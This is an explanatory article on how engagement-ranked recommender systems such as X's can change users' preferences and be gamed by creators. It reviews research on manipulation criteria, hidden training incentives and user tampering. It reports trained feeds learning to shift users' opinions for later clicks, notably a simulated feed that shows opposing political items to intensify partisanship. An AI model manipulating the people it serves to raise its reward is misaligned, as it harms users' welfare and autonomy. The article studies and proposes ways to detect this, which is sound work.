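# How recommender systems change what users want, how outsiders exploit them, and how to detect both

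## How recommender systems rank, and where they can change a user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs, products or adverts, for a particular user. Large services use one because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. The company that runs the system is its operator. Most large social media operators rank items by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The software estimates how much a user would engage with each item and puts the items with the highest estimates first.

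What people see can change what they later want, believe or feel, so a system that ranks by users' responses may end up changing those users. A place near the top of a feed can also bring in money or votes, so advertisers, sellers, creators and political groups study the ranking and shape their material to suit it. Both effects are hard to identify because tastes also change for other reasons and some posts spread because people like them. Anyone who wants to show that a particular system has changed its users, or that an outsider has exploited it, needs to know which parts of the system to examine.

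### From a pool of posts to a feed

The best-documented recommender system is that of X, formerly Twitter, which has published large parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of its main feed, the For You timeline. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. A model then predicts how the user would engage with each post. Filters before and after the prediction remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with adverts and other modules.

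Bekavac and Mayer traced how the system scores one post, a reply by a paying subscriber, for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. One of about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow retrieves the reply. The system checks that it is under 48 hours old and not a duplicate. Other services add information about its author and its similarity to the viewer's interests. The ranking model then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the base score. The default settings multiply this score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow its author, which leaves 56% of the base score.

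The weighted sum is the heart of the process:

score = Σ w_k × p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability that this user will make response k, such as a like or a reply, and w_k is the weight that the operator gives to that response. In March 2023, Twitter published a set of weights with its first code release. Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter soon replaced the first list, which it described as a leftover from earlier management. The corrected list gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

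For example, two posts might compete for the same reader under those 2023 weights. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

- Post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.020 + 0.675 = 0.695

B ranks first with nearly four times the score, although the reader is two and a half times as likely to like A. The two positive terms don't show whether B asks an interesting question or insults somebody. The 2023 list also included penalties of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. With a 1% chance of negative feedback, B would lose 0.74 and score −0.045, well below A. This formula therefore favors provocative posts when they draw replies from people who don't also complain.

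The reader then responds or scrolls past, and the system uses that reaction in two ways. It adds the reaction to the reader's history, which the model takes as an input the next time it scores a post for that person. It also adds the reaction to the model's training data, which affects what other people see. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) describes both uses at Twitter, where engineers trained the ranking models on data from most users and left out only the control group of an experiment. Such data record responses to posts that an earlier ranking showed someone, and give little evidence of how people would have responded to the rest.

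### What X has published since 2023

The weights in the example are out of date. X updated its code in 2025 but withheld the new weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the update, all set to zero by default, so readers could see which responses could count toward the score but not how much. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to. X describes the new prediction model as a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, adapted from the company's language model Grok. The final score is still a weighted combination of the model's predictions.

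On 13 August 2026, X published its weighting parameters again, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's stated aim that people should be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach". Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that the reply weight had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0. Most of the other August figures below come from JOPR's walkthrough of the new code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The figure for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release.

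| Predicted response | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | none | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, all negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights for likes and replies, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.27, so B still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. A would overtake B only if a reply counted for less than one and a half times as much as a like. JOPR found that one of X's newer rules raises the reply weight on an original post from 5 to 20 when the reader and the author follow each other, which would raise B's score to 1.02 and widen the gap again.

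The weights change often. By early December 2026, on Mick's reading, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. This is one user's account, made with the help of a language model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that operators adjust their weights so often that they store them apart from the code. An investigator who wants to explain what a user saw in June therefore needs the weights that were running in June.

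As JOPR explains, each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will do something. People easily misread the weights as multiplying a count of what others have already done. After the August release, for example, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large for such a small probability to affect the score.

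Even with a full list of weights, nobody outside the company can work out the predicted probabilities for a real user without the trained model and that user's history. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. A post's score also doesn't translate directly into audience size. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. The true gain depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them, and only the operator can measure it.

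### What a response reveals about a person

The operator records only a user's behaviour, and the formula receives nothing else, but a feed might also change the user's beliefs, attitudes, preferences and mood. Suppose a woman's feed fills up with videos about a plan to close a local street to cars. She may come to think that the closure will bankrupt the shops, which is a belief, something she takes to be true. She may grow hostile to the council, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of something. If she would now rather watch street politics than cookery, her preferences have changed, because a preference is how a person values things relative to one another. Her irritation on a given evening is a mood and will probably pass. Her replies and viewing time are behaviour.

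A user's behaviour, preferences and beliefs can change separately. She may reply twice as often during a bad week and still want exactly what she wanted before. She may stop clicking on cookery posts because the feed has stopped showing them. A preference shift is a change in a user's preferences over time, whatever caused it and whether or not the user welcomes it. Investigators can't observe a preference shift directly, so they infer it from choices or from answers to questions. A change in clicks alone therefore doesn't establish a change in preference, let alone in belief.

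Even an operator that meant well and recorded everything would still have trouble telling what users want, because people often do things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that aims to make its users better off but observes only their engagement, when the users' preferences are inconsistent. The model reproduces long sessions from which people get very little, as well as platform changes that raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit, or go "cold turkey".

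An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that reading a post takes time worth half a point to a user. At first she reads 20 posts a day, each worth one point to her on reflection, so she gains 10 points a day. The operator then switches to posts that are harder to stop reading but less worth having read. She now reads 60 a day at 0.55 points each, and her daily gain falls to 3 points. Another change in the same direction raises her reading to 100 posts a day at 0.49 points each, so she loses a point a day. She keeps scrolling because the next post is always hard to resist, but in a calmer moment she decides the app isn't worth her time and deletes it. The operator's chart of her daily reading rises from 20 posts to 60 to 100 and then drops to zero, so the changes look successful until she leaves.

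Engagement is still some evidence of what people want. In the same model, whether a rise in engagement helps or harms users depends on how the content changed, and some changes make users both more engaged and happier. An operator cannot tell from engagement figures alone whether a rise helped or harmed users.

Some responses may be better evidence than others of what users want. Li and Gao class replies as slow and effortful and likes as quick reactions. On that view, a ranking that weights replies heavily rewards thought. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up on average 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones, which suggests that rewarding replies need not favour the worst material. But replies do not measure satisfaction, because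 a furious reply also takes effort. Li and Gao also cite an audit which found that X's ranking amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

Viewing time is even weaker evidence. Narayanan was glad to see no sign of it in the 2023 formula, arguing that ranking by viewing time promotes material people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights include it at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a score as a like predicted with certainty.

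### Where a change can start

A recommender system can change its users because of the objective its operator chose, because of how the system adapts as it learns, or because third parties (anyone other than the operator and the user) try to influence what it recommends.

The operator decides which responses count and for how much. Li and Gao distinguish the platform's judgement about how much a reply is worth from the machine learning task of predicting whether someone will reply. People chose the 13.5 and, later, the 5.0. They may not have foreseen the effects on users, but their decisions leave traces in configuration files, internal experiments and the memories of staff, which an investigator with enough access can find.

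Adaptation does not require such a decision. Suppose the woman with the street-closure videos replies to three of them in one evening. The system now predicts a higher probability that she will reply to the next one, so it shows her more of them, and she has more to reply to. Nobody at the company chose this subject for her or wrote code that refers to it. Finding the cause means examining the system's policy, which is the rule that turns a user's history into the next set of items, and the training that produced it. Training for engagement over weeks, instead of for the next response alone, can reinforce recommendations because of how they change the user.

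Third parties can supply items made to suit the ranking, or they can fake the responses. Mick's thread illustrates the first method, ending with long lists of what the algorithm "likes" and "doesn't like" for people who want reach. A writer who learns that a reply carries ten times the weight of a like has a reason to end a post with a taunt. X evidently sees this as a problem. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X, these posts get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was in effect.

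Faked responses affect ranking indirectly. A thousand hired accounts that report a post do not subtract 234 points each, because the formula uses each viewer's predicted probability of reporting. JOPR adds that coordinated reports could still do damage through the training data or through moderation, which are separate from the formula. Openness about ranking helps both the people who run such campaigns and the people trying to catch them. Bekavac and Mayer, who want more disclosure, accept that publishing every moderation threshold would help coordinated groups stay below those thresholds. Narayanan argued in 2023 that operators can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, as long as they still employ the engineers to do so.

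These three causes can also combine. For example, an operator might raise the weight on replies, creators might write bait to collect them, and the model might learn from the replies that the bait attracts. If a user became angrier over a year of this, an investigator could not tell from engagement records alone how much each cause contributed.

Investigators therefore first decide which changes in preference count as manipulation, then read the training objective to see whether it rewards causing them. They estimate the likely effects before release, audit the live system from outside, and run randomised experiments on users who have agreed to take part. They then look for exploitation by creators, fake accounts and advertisers. Finally, they change the ranking and test whether the change worked.

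## Deciding which changes in preference count as manipulation

Every recommendation influences someone, if only by showing them one video instead of another, so evidence that a feed changed its users isn't enough to establish manipulation. Investigators also need a criterion for which changes count, and they should choose it before looking at the data so that they can't pick one that condemns the changes they dislike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

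Sam, an invented user, watches a video to learn how to mend his flat bicycle tyre. His feed offers more cycling videos, and six months later he rides to work and spends his Sundays with a cycling club. In another version, Sam watches a clip of someone playing online slot machines. His feed offers more, and six months later he watches gambling streams until four in the morning and has started to bet. The operator's records look alike in both versions because viewing time rises in a single category. If people called either case manipulation, most would pick the gambling one, and a good criterion should give a reason that somebody could check.

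### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they work openly, persuasion by offering reasons and coercion by removing options. Deception is a form of manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason.

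The difference between the two Sams has to come from exploitation, because the system is equally covert with both. The cyclist knows no more than the gambler about why his feed looks as it does, and would find it just as hard to find out. But the system exploits a weakness if it shows the gambler more slot machines when he is tired and has just lost money.

According to a newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, cited by Susser and colleagues, the company could work out from young people's activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target adverts at teenagers. Such documents show that a company could exploit a weakness, but an investigator would still need evidence that it did so.

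*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for terms in that law, treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Sam may know that the app keeps him up at night and go on watching anyway. Covertness also doesn't show how much someone has been harmed. Susser and colleagues consider lost autonomy the main harm, but a reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether autonomy was lost.

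### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when nobody at the company chose gambling for Sam. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) address systems that manipulate people without any designer intending it. They describe four marks of manipulation, which different definitions combine in different ways.

A system has an incentive to change Sam if changing him raises its reward in training. Suppose recommendations affect his tastes, his tastes affect what he watches later, and training rewards the system for that viewing. A causal path then runs from the system's actions, through Sam's tastes, to its reward. The system may still never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little data to learn how.

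Intent here means that the system's behaviour follows a systematic pattern that looks like planning towards an objective, rather than occurring by accident. It does not imply that the system has a mind. One possible test is to change how users respond and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which Sam is unaware of what the system is trying to change. Interviewers can ask him about this, but his answers may be unreliable because he may misunderstand the system and because people tend to say yes when asked whether an app has changed them. Harm means that Sam would have been better off if the system had acted differently.

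A system rewarded for viewing time gains as much from a cyclist who watches race footage every night as from a gambler. Incentive, intent and covertness could therefore be the same in the two stories, with harm the only difference. Harm is easy to judge when someone loses sleep and money, but it would be much harder to judge if the feed had changed Sam's politics. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn more, even when the students asked for it.

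Incentive and intent still matter to an investigator because they help her predict whether the harm will happen again. One user ruined by gambling might be an accident, but if the system's training also rewards turning users into gamblers, she should expect more such cases.

### What the person would endorse

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. At two in the morning, Sam wants another stream but wishes he didn't, while the cyclist is glad that he wants to ride. Under the resulting criterion, a feed wrongs Sam when it strengthens desires he would reject on reflection. This criterion sorts the two cases correctly without requiring an outsider to judge which hobbies are good.

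It is hard to decide which changes in preference count as manipulation because behaviour, including engagement, doesn't reveal what someone endorses. In Brown's example, a viewer who stops on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, hate it, or have looked up because his spouse was talking.

An investigator can ask people what they want on reflection, or give them a way to act on it. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let participants set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, though it doesn't show that recommendations created the unwanted desire.

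### If people construct preferences as they choose

Sam may have no settled preferences for a feed to respect or violate, though all this seems to assume that he has some. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. People can rank the same options differently under methods of asking that ought to be equivalent, which led Slovic to ask in what sense preferences exist at all.

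Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that acting can create a preference. People mistake the effect of a passing circumstance for a lasting taste and then behave accordingly. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe a case in which thinking about the digits of their social security numbers led people to set very different prices for a bottle of wine. The influence of such arbitrary starting points can persist through a long series of decisions and look like a stable taste.

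Sam may have watched cycling videos because he had a flat tyre, noticed himself watching, and concluded that he liked cycling. His gambling could have begun the same way. In neither case would the feed have replaced a truer preference, so an investigator could not show that it had corrupted what Sam really wanted. Even whether Sam says he endorses either preference might depend on how the question is worded.

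I think this objection defeats any criterion that depends on a true preference lying underneath.

 

It doesn't follow that every way of forming a preference is as good as every other. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that people construct preferences through interaction, and still propose limits on what a system may do to them. One limit compares users' preferences under the system's policy, π, with their preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

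Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t is preferences at time t, E is the average over possible histories, and d is a distance between the two averages. Kanwal and Tran cap both this distance at each step and its sum across steps.

For example, researchers might ask users like Sam every month what share of a free evening they would give to gambling streams. Under the baseline feed, the average answer stays at 5%. Under the live feed, it is 10%, then 20%, then 35%. The monthly gaps between the two feeds are 5, 15 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 50. A monthly cap of 20 points would rule out the live feed, and so would a total cap of 40. The same caps would rule out an equally rapid shift toward cycling, because they limit the amount of influence regardless of its value.

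The result also depends on the baseline. This might be the natural preference shift, which is the change that would have occurred without the recommender's steering. For teaching software, it might be the effect of a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone already heading toward addiction.

Investigators can also compare the processes. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference. If Sam bets because the streams have convinced him that regular players come out ahead, an investigator can show that he is mistaken without knowing his true preferences. *How are preferences revealed* lists five conditions that make people's choices more likely to depart from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects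 come at different times. The gambler could easily face all five. The next stream starts automatically, the odds are hard to work out, he has never gambled before, a casino may sponsor the streamer, and he has fun tonight but faces the debt next month. The cyclist is also a beginner and a target for marketing, but he has to get up and ride, and he finds out right away if the ride is miserable.

The objection is also weaker when people already hold firm commitments. Research reviewed by Kanwal and Tran suggests that making a choice changes preferences mainly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. Sam may never have had a view on cycling videos, but if he had spent years saving for a house, the gambling streams would work against a commitment he formed before he saw them.

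### Learning what one likes

Sometimes a person whose preferences seem to have changed has only learned what they like. Sam may never have tried cycling before but would always have loved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes learning what an experience is like from changing one's core preferences, although an experience such as falling in love can involve both.

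Feeds can prompt such discoveries. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. People can also draw false conclusions from their feeds. In Brown's invented example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of conservative religious content only because the system is responding to her neighbourhood. She decides that she must behave like a conservative and pulls away from her relatives.

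Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, give a mathematical account of discovery. In their model a person's tastes never change, but she doesn't know them and has to estimate them from experience. After each experience she updates:

new estimate = old estimate + ω × (enjoyment felt − enjoyment expected)

The weight ω depends on which things she has experienced together. If she has always experienced two things together, she can't tell which of them she enjoyed.

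In their two-item example, the person undervalues one item by 0.2 and overvalues the other by 0.2. For Sam, suppose an evening of cycling videos is truly worth 0.7 and an evening of gambling streams 0.3, but he believes both are worth 0.5. So far he has had one evening of each alone and one long evening with a full dose of both. The table gives the average result of his next evening.

| Next evening | Expected enjoyment | Actual enjoyment | New estimate, cycling | New estimate, gambling |
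|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cycling, half gambling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% cycling, 40% gambling | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| All cycling | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.460 |

When he splits the evening equally between cycling and gambling, his two errors cancel, so he learns nothing and could keep doing this indefinitely. When he spends 60% of the evening cycling, he has a better time than he expected but can't tell why, and he raises his opinion of gambling, which he already overrated. Only an evening spent entirely on cycling corrects both errors.

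Della Lena and colleagues show that an operator who doesn't know Sam's tastes can slow his learning most effectively by continuing to recommend the combinations that already dominate his history. A feed could therefore keep him from discovering that gambling bores him without changing his tastes, and an investigator who looked only for changed preferences would miss it.

Based on the model, researchers could test whether feeds changed users' tastes or only helped users discover them by giving users who have had different feeds the same varied selection for a while. If the feeds affected only what users knew about their tastes, their ratings should converge. Persistent differences would suggest that tastes changed, although ratings could also stay apart for some time if users learn their tastes slowly.

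### When the earlier and later self disagree

Suppose Sam's tastes really have changed. The thought of gambling every night would have horrified him in January, but by July he calls it the best part of his day. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that letting people judge their own welfare gives no unique answer when an experience transforms them, because they might be happy with their choice either way.

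*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 at first and at +100 once converted. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step onwards. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement come close to optimising this sum.

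Judging everything by Bob's final view makes the problem worse. The system then benefits from converting Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect. A system can meet any standard based only on people's later views by changing them until they approve. Kanwal and Tran's formal version of reflective endorsement uses the person's view at the end of the period, so the case of a contented gambler would pass. Their separate caps on influence might catch it.

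Judging a change only by the earlier self's preferences blocks that route but also rules out growth. If Sam thought in January that cyclists were a menace, Sam's later enjoyment of cycling would not count, however great. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system records his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him believing, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. The earlier self may also not get what it hoped for. In another of the 2024 examples, Derek longs to be a poet and the system encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life and receives a reward of −10 per step.

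Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having the system do nothing. The gambling feed fails because Sam in January would object to it. The cycling feed passes if he was indifferent to cycling in January, but it could fail if he loathed cyclists then. In many settings, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

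They also point out that people's intuitions can reverse when the story changes but the numbers stay the same, so the ratings alone can't show which change was legitimate. If cycling replaces conspiracy theories in Bob's example, ratings of −100 and then +100 describe a man who hated exercise until he took it up.

An investigator can question users both before and after their preferences change. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues suggests asking them in advance how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The case is fairly easy to judge if the two answers agree, but if they conflict, the investigator has to rely more on evidence of how the change happened, such as whether the new taste rests on a false belief or an exploited weakness. Preferably, someone other than the operator should ask the questions,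 because users who want to spend less time on a service are bad for its business.

| Criterion | What an investigator must measure | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether users can find out what is steering them, and whether the system targets a weakness | Users cannot explain the ranking |
| Incentive | Whether changing users raises the system's reward in training | Users changed |
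| Intent | Whether the system adapts to preserve its influence when users' responses change | One harmful recommendation |
| Harm | Users' welfare under the system and under a stated alternative | A difference from how users were at the start |
| Reflective endorsement | Users' considered views of their own desires, and whether they use tools to restrain them | Clicks or viewing time |
| Bounded influence | The gap between preferences under the live feed and under a baseline, at each step and in total | A change with no baseline |
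| Discovery or change | Whether ratings converge after users have had the same varied experience | A new pattern of choices |
| Agreement between selves | Views recorded before the change and again after it | Approval from the later self alone |

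## Checking whether the training objective rewards changing users

Before a recommender system has served anyone, investigators can look for an incentive to change users, because that incentive depends on what the engineers reward and how long after a recommendation they count its results.

Suppose engineers train a news feed to predict which topic each reader will click on next. The readers choose football half the time and politics half the time, so a model with no other information is right 50% of the time. The engineers could raise its accuracy by giving it better information, such as whether there is a match that day. But accuracy would also rise if the feed showed so much football that readers came to click on it 90% of the time. A model that always predicted football would then be right 90% of the time, even with no new information about the readers.

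Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe these two ways to improve accuracy. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. A feed's input data come from its users, so the data may shift because users' tastes change or because the mix of users changes, as when inflammatory articles please people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Some shifts are welcome. A device that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its designers intended. But the designers of a news feed probably wanted it to predict users better without making them more predictable.

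### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does, so Krueger and colleagues define four terms. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and a large enough model, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the trained system behaves that way.

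For example, readers with mixed tastes may be so hard to predict that a feed's accuracy would rise if they left, which creates an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is probably hidden from a model that is updated after each click, because the updates don't depend on who comes back next month. But suppose the engineers train twenty such models, run each on its own group of readers for a month and keep the most accurate. This selection favors a model that happened to drive away its difficult readers. It can therefore reveal the incentive without any change to how the individual models are trained, although the surviving model might still not pursue it.

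An investigator can establish that an incentive is present by studying the design. They have to test the learning algorithm to find out whether the incentive is revealed, and examine the trained system's behaviour to find out whether it is pursued.

### Unit tests for a learning algorithm

A complicated system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive just because the task is too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests simple enough that an algorithm capable of learning the unwanted behaviour should learn it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

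One of them tests supervised learning, in which a model learns to match known answers. In every round the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂:

y₁ ~ N(0, s × σ²)  and  y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N gives the average and variance of each number. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But s is 0 if the learner's last guess for y₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Guessing above 0.5 for y₂ therefore makes y₁ exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

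If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ has an error of about 1.25 on y₂ and none on y₁. Its worse guess raises the error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. Similarly, a worse recommendation today might make a feed's user more predictable tomorrow.

An algorithm passes if its guesses for y₂ stay near zero. Ordinary training, which adjusts the learner to reduce its current error, almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner whose guesses had drifted above 0.5 had easier rounds, so its error was low when the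 learners were compared, and the procedure copied it.

Setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards does not reliably hide the incentive from it either. In another unit test, the learner can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with a discount factor (the weight on future rewards) of zero. It should always have defected, but in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, it kept cooperating most of the time. The algorithm tended to repeat its last action, so most of its cooperation followed earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher anyway, and this raised its estimate of the value of cooperating. An investigator who finds a discount factor of zero in a configuration file should still test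 the algorithm.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that any benefit from changing the users goes to the next learner. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some runs with small populations and frequent comparisons.

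Context swapping made no significant difference to how population-based training changed users in a simulated news feed. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article makes them more interested in that type, and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, and it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users sooner and further. Context swapping uses copies of the environment that start with the same users but become different over time, so a recommendation that suits one copy may not suit another.

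Population-based training increased the shift only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak prototype could miss the problem.

Companies often choose between models by comparing them on live users for several weeks (an A/B test). This resembles the selection step in population-based training, so an investigator should ask how the operator selects models as well as how it trains them. The parallel is an inference, since Krueger and colleagues did not test any company's selection process.

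### From a recommendation to an opinion to a later click

To check whether an incentive exists in a particular product, an investigator can draw a causal influence diagram. Its points represent the system's decisions, its rewards and the variables between them, and its arrows run from cause to effect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use the diagram to identify which variables a system could have an incentive to observe and which to control.

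Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw such a diagram for a media feed in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for opinions and interests that the records don't capture.

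Once the diagram includes this hidden variable, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. The system may recommend an article that Alice clicks on, which is what the designers intended. Or it may recommend an article on Monday that changes her opinion in a way that makes her more likely to click on a different article on Friday. Friday's click also counts as reward, so Monday's recommendation can get some of the credit.

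A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its reward by changing that variable. In the diagram, the variable must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, as Alice's hidden opinion does. The path alone does not show that the system will influence her. The system must also be able to change her opinion in a way that raises its reward, and it must learn how to do so in training.

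Kasirzadeh and Evans call the result user tampering, meaning that the system changes users' opinions or tastes as part of a policy for getting more engagement later. Their formal definition suggests a test in which researchers train the same algorithm twice on simulated users, once where recommendations can change the users' opinions or tastes and once where they can't. If the two resulting policies ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the policy from the first run exploits user tampering.

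They also built a simulation in which a feed makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. There are five types of user, from strong left to strong right. A strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's items by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping that chance at 75%. Centrists' chances of clicking don't change.

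Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last item counted for 97% as much as a click on the first. With left-wing users, the trained policy spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing items, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user not used in training.

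Some arithmetic shows why this strategy pays. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't state the average size of the random factor, so suppose that each right-wing item raises a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a tenth. Thirty left-wing items yield 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. The feed could instead start with seven right-wing items:

- Seven right-wing items: 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 clicks. Meanwhile, the chance of a click on a left-wing item rises to 0.4 × 1.1⁷ = 0.78, which the ceiling cuts to 0.75.
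- Twenty-three left-wing items: 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks.

The total is about 18 clicks, 50% more than before. A myopic learner, which considers only the next response, compares 0.4 with 0.1 at every step, so it never gives up clicks now to get more later. With these numbers, showing even one opposing item increases total clicks only if the system counts at least nine responses.

The size of the effect matters too. If each opposing item raised the chance by 2% instead of 10%, showing one would lose clicks over 30 recommendations but gain them over 300. A longer horizon can therefore make even small effects on users worth exploiting.

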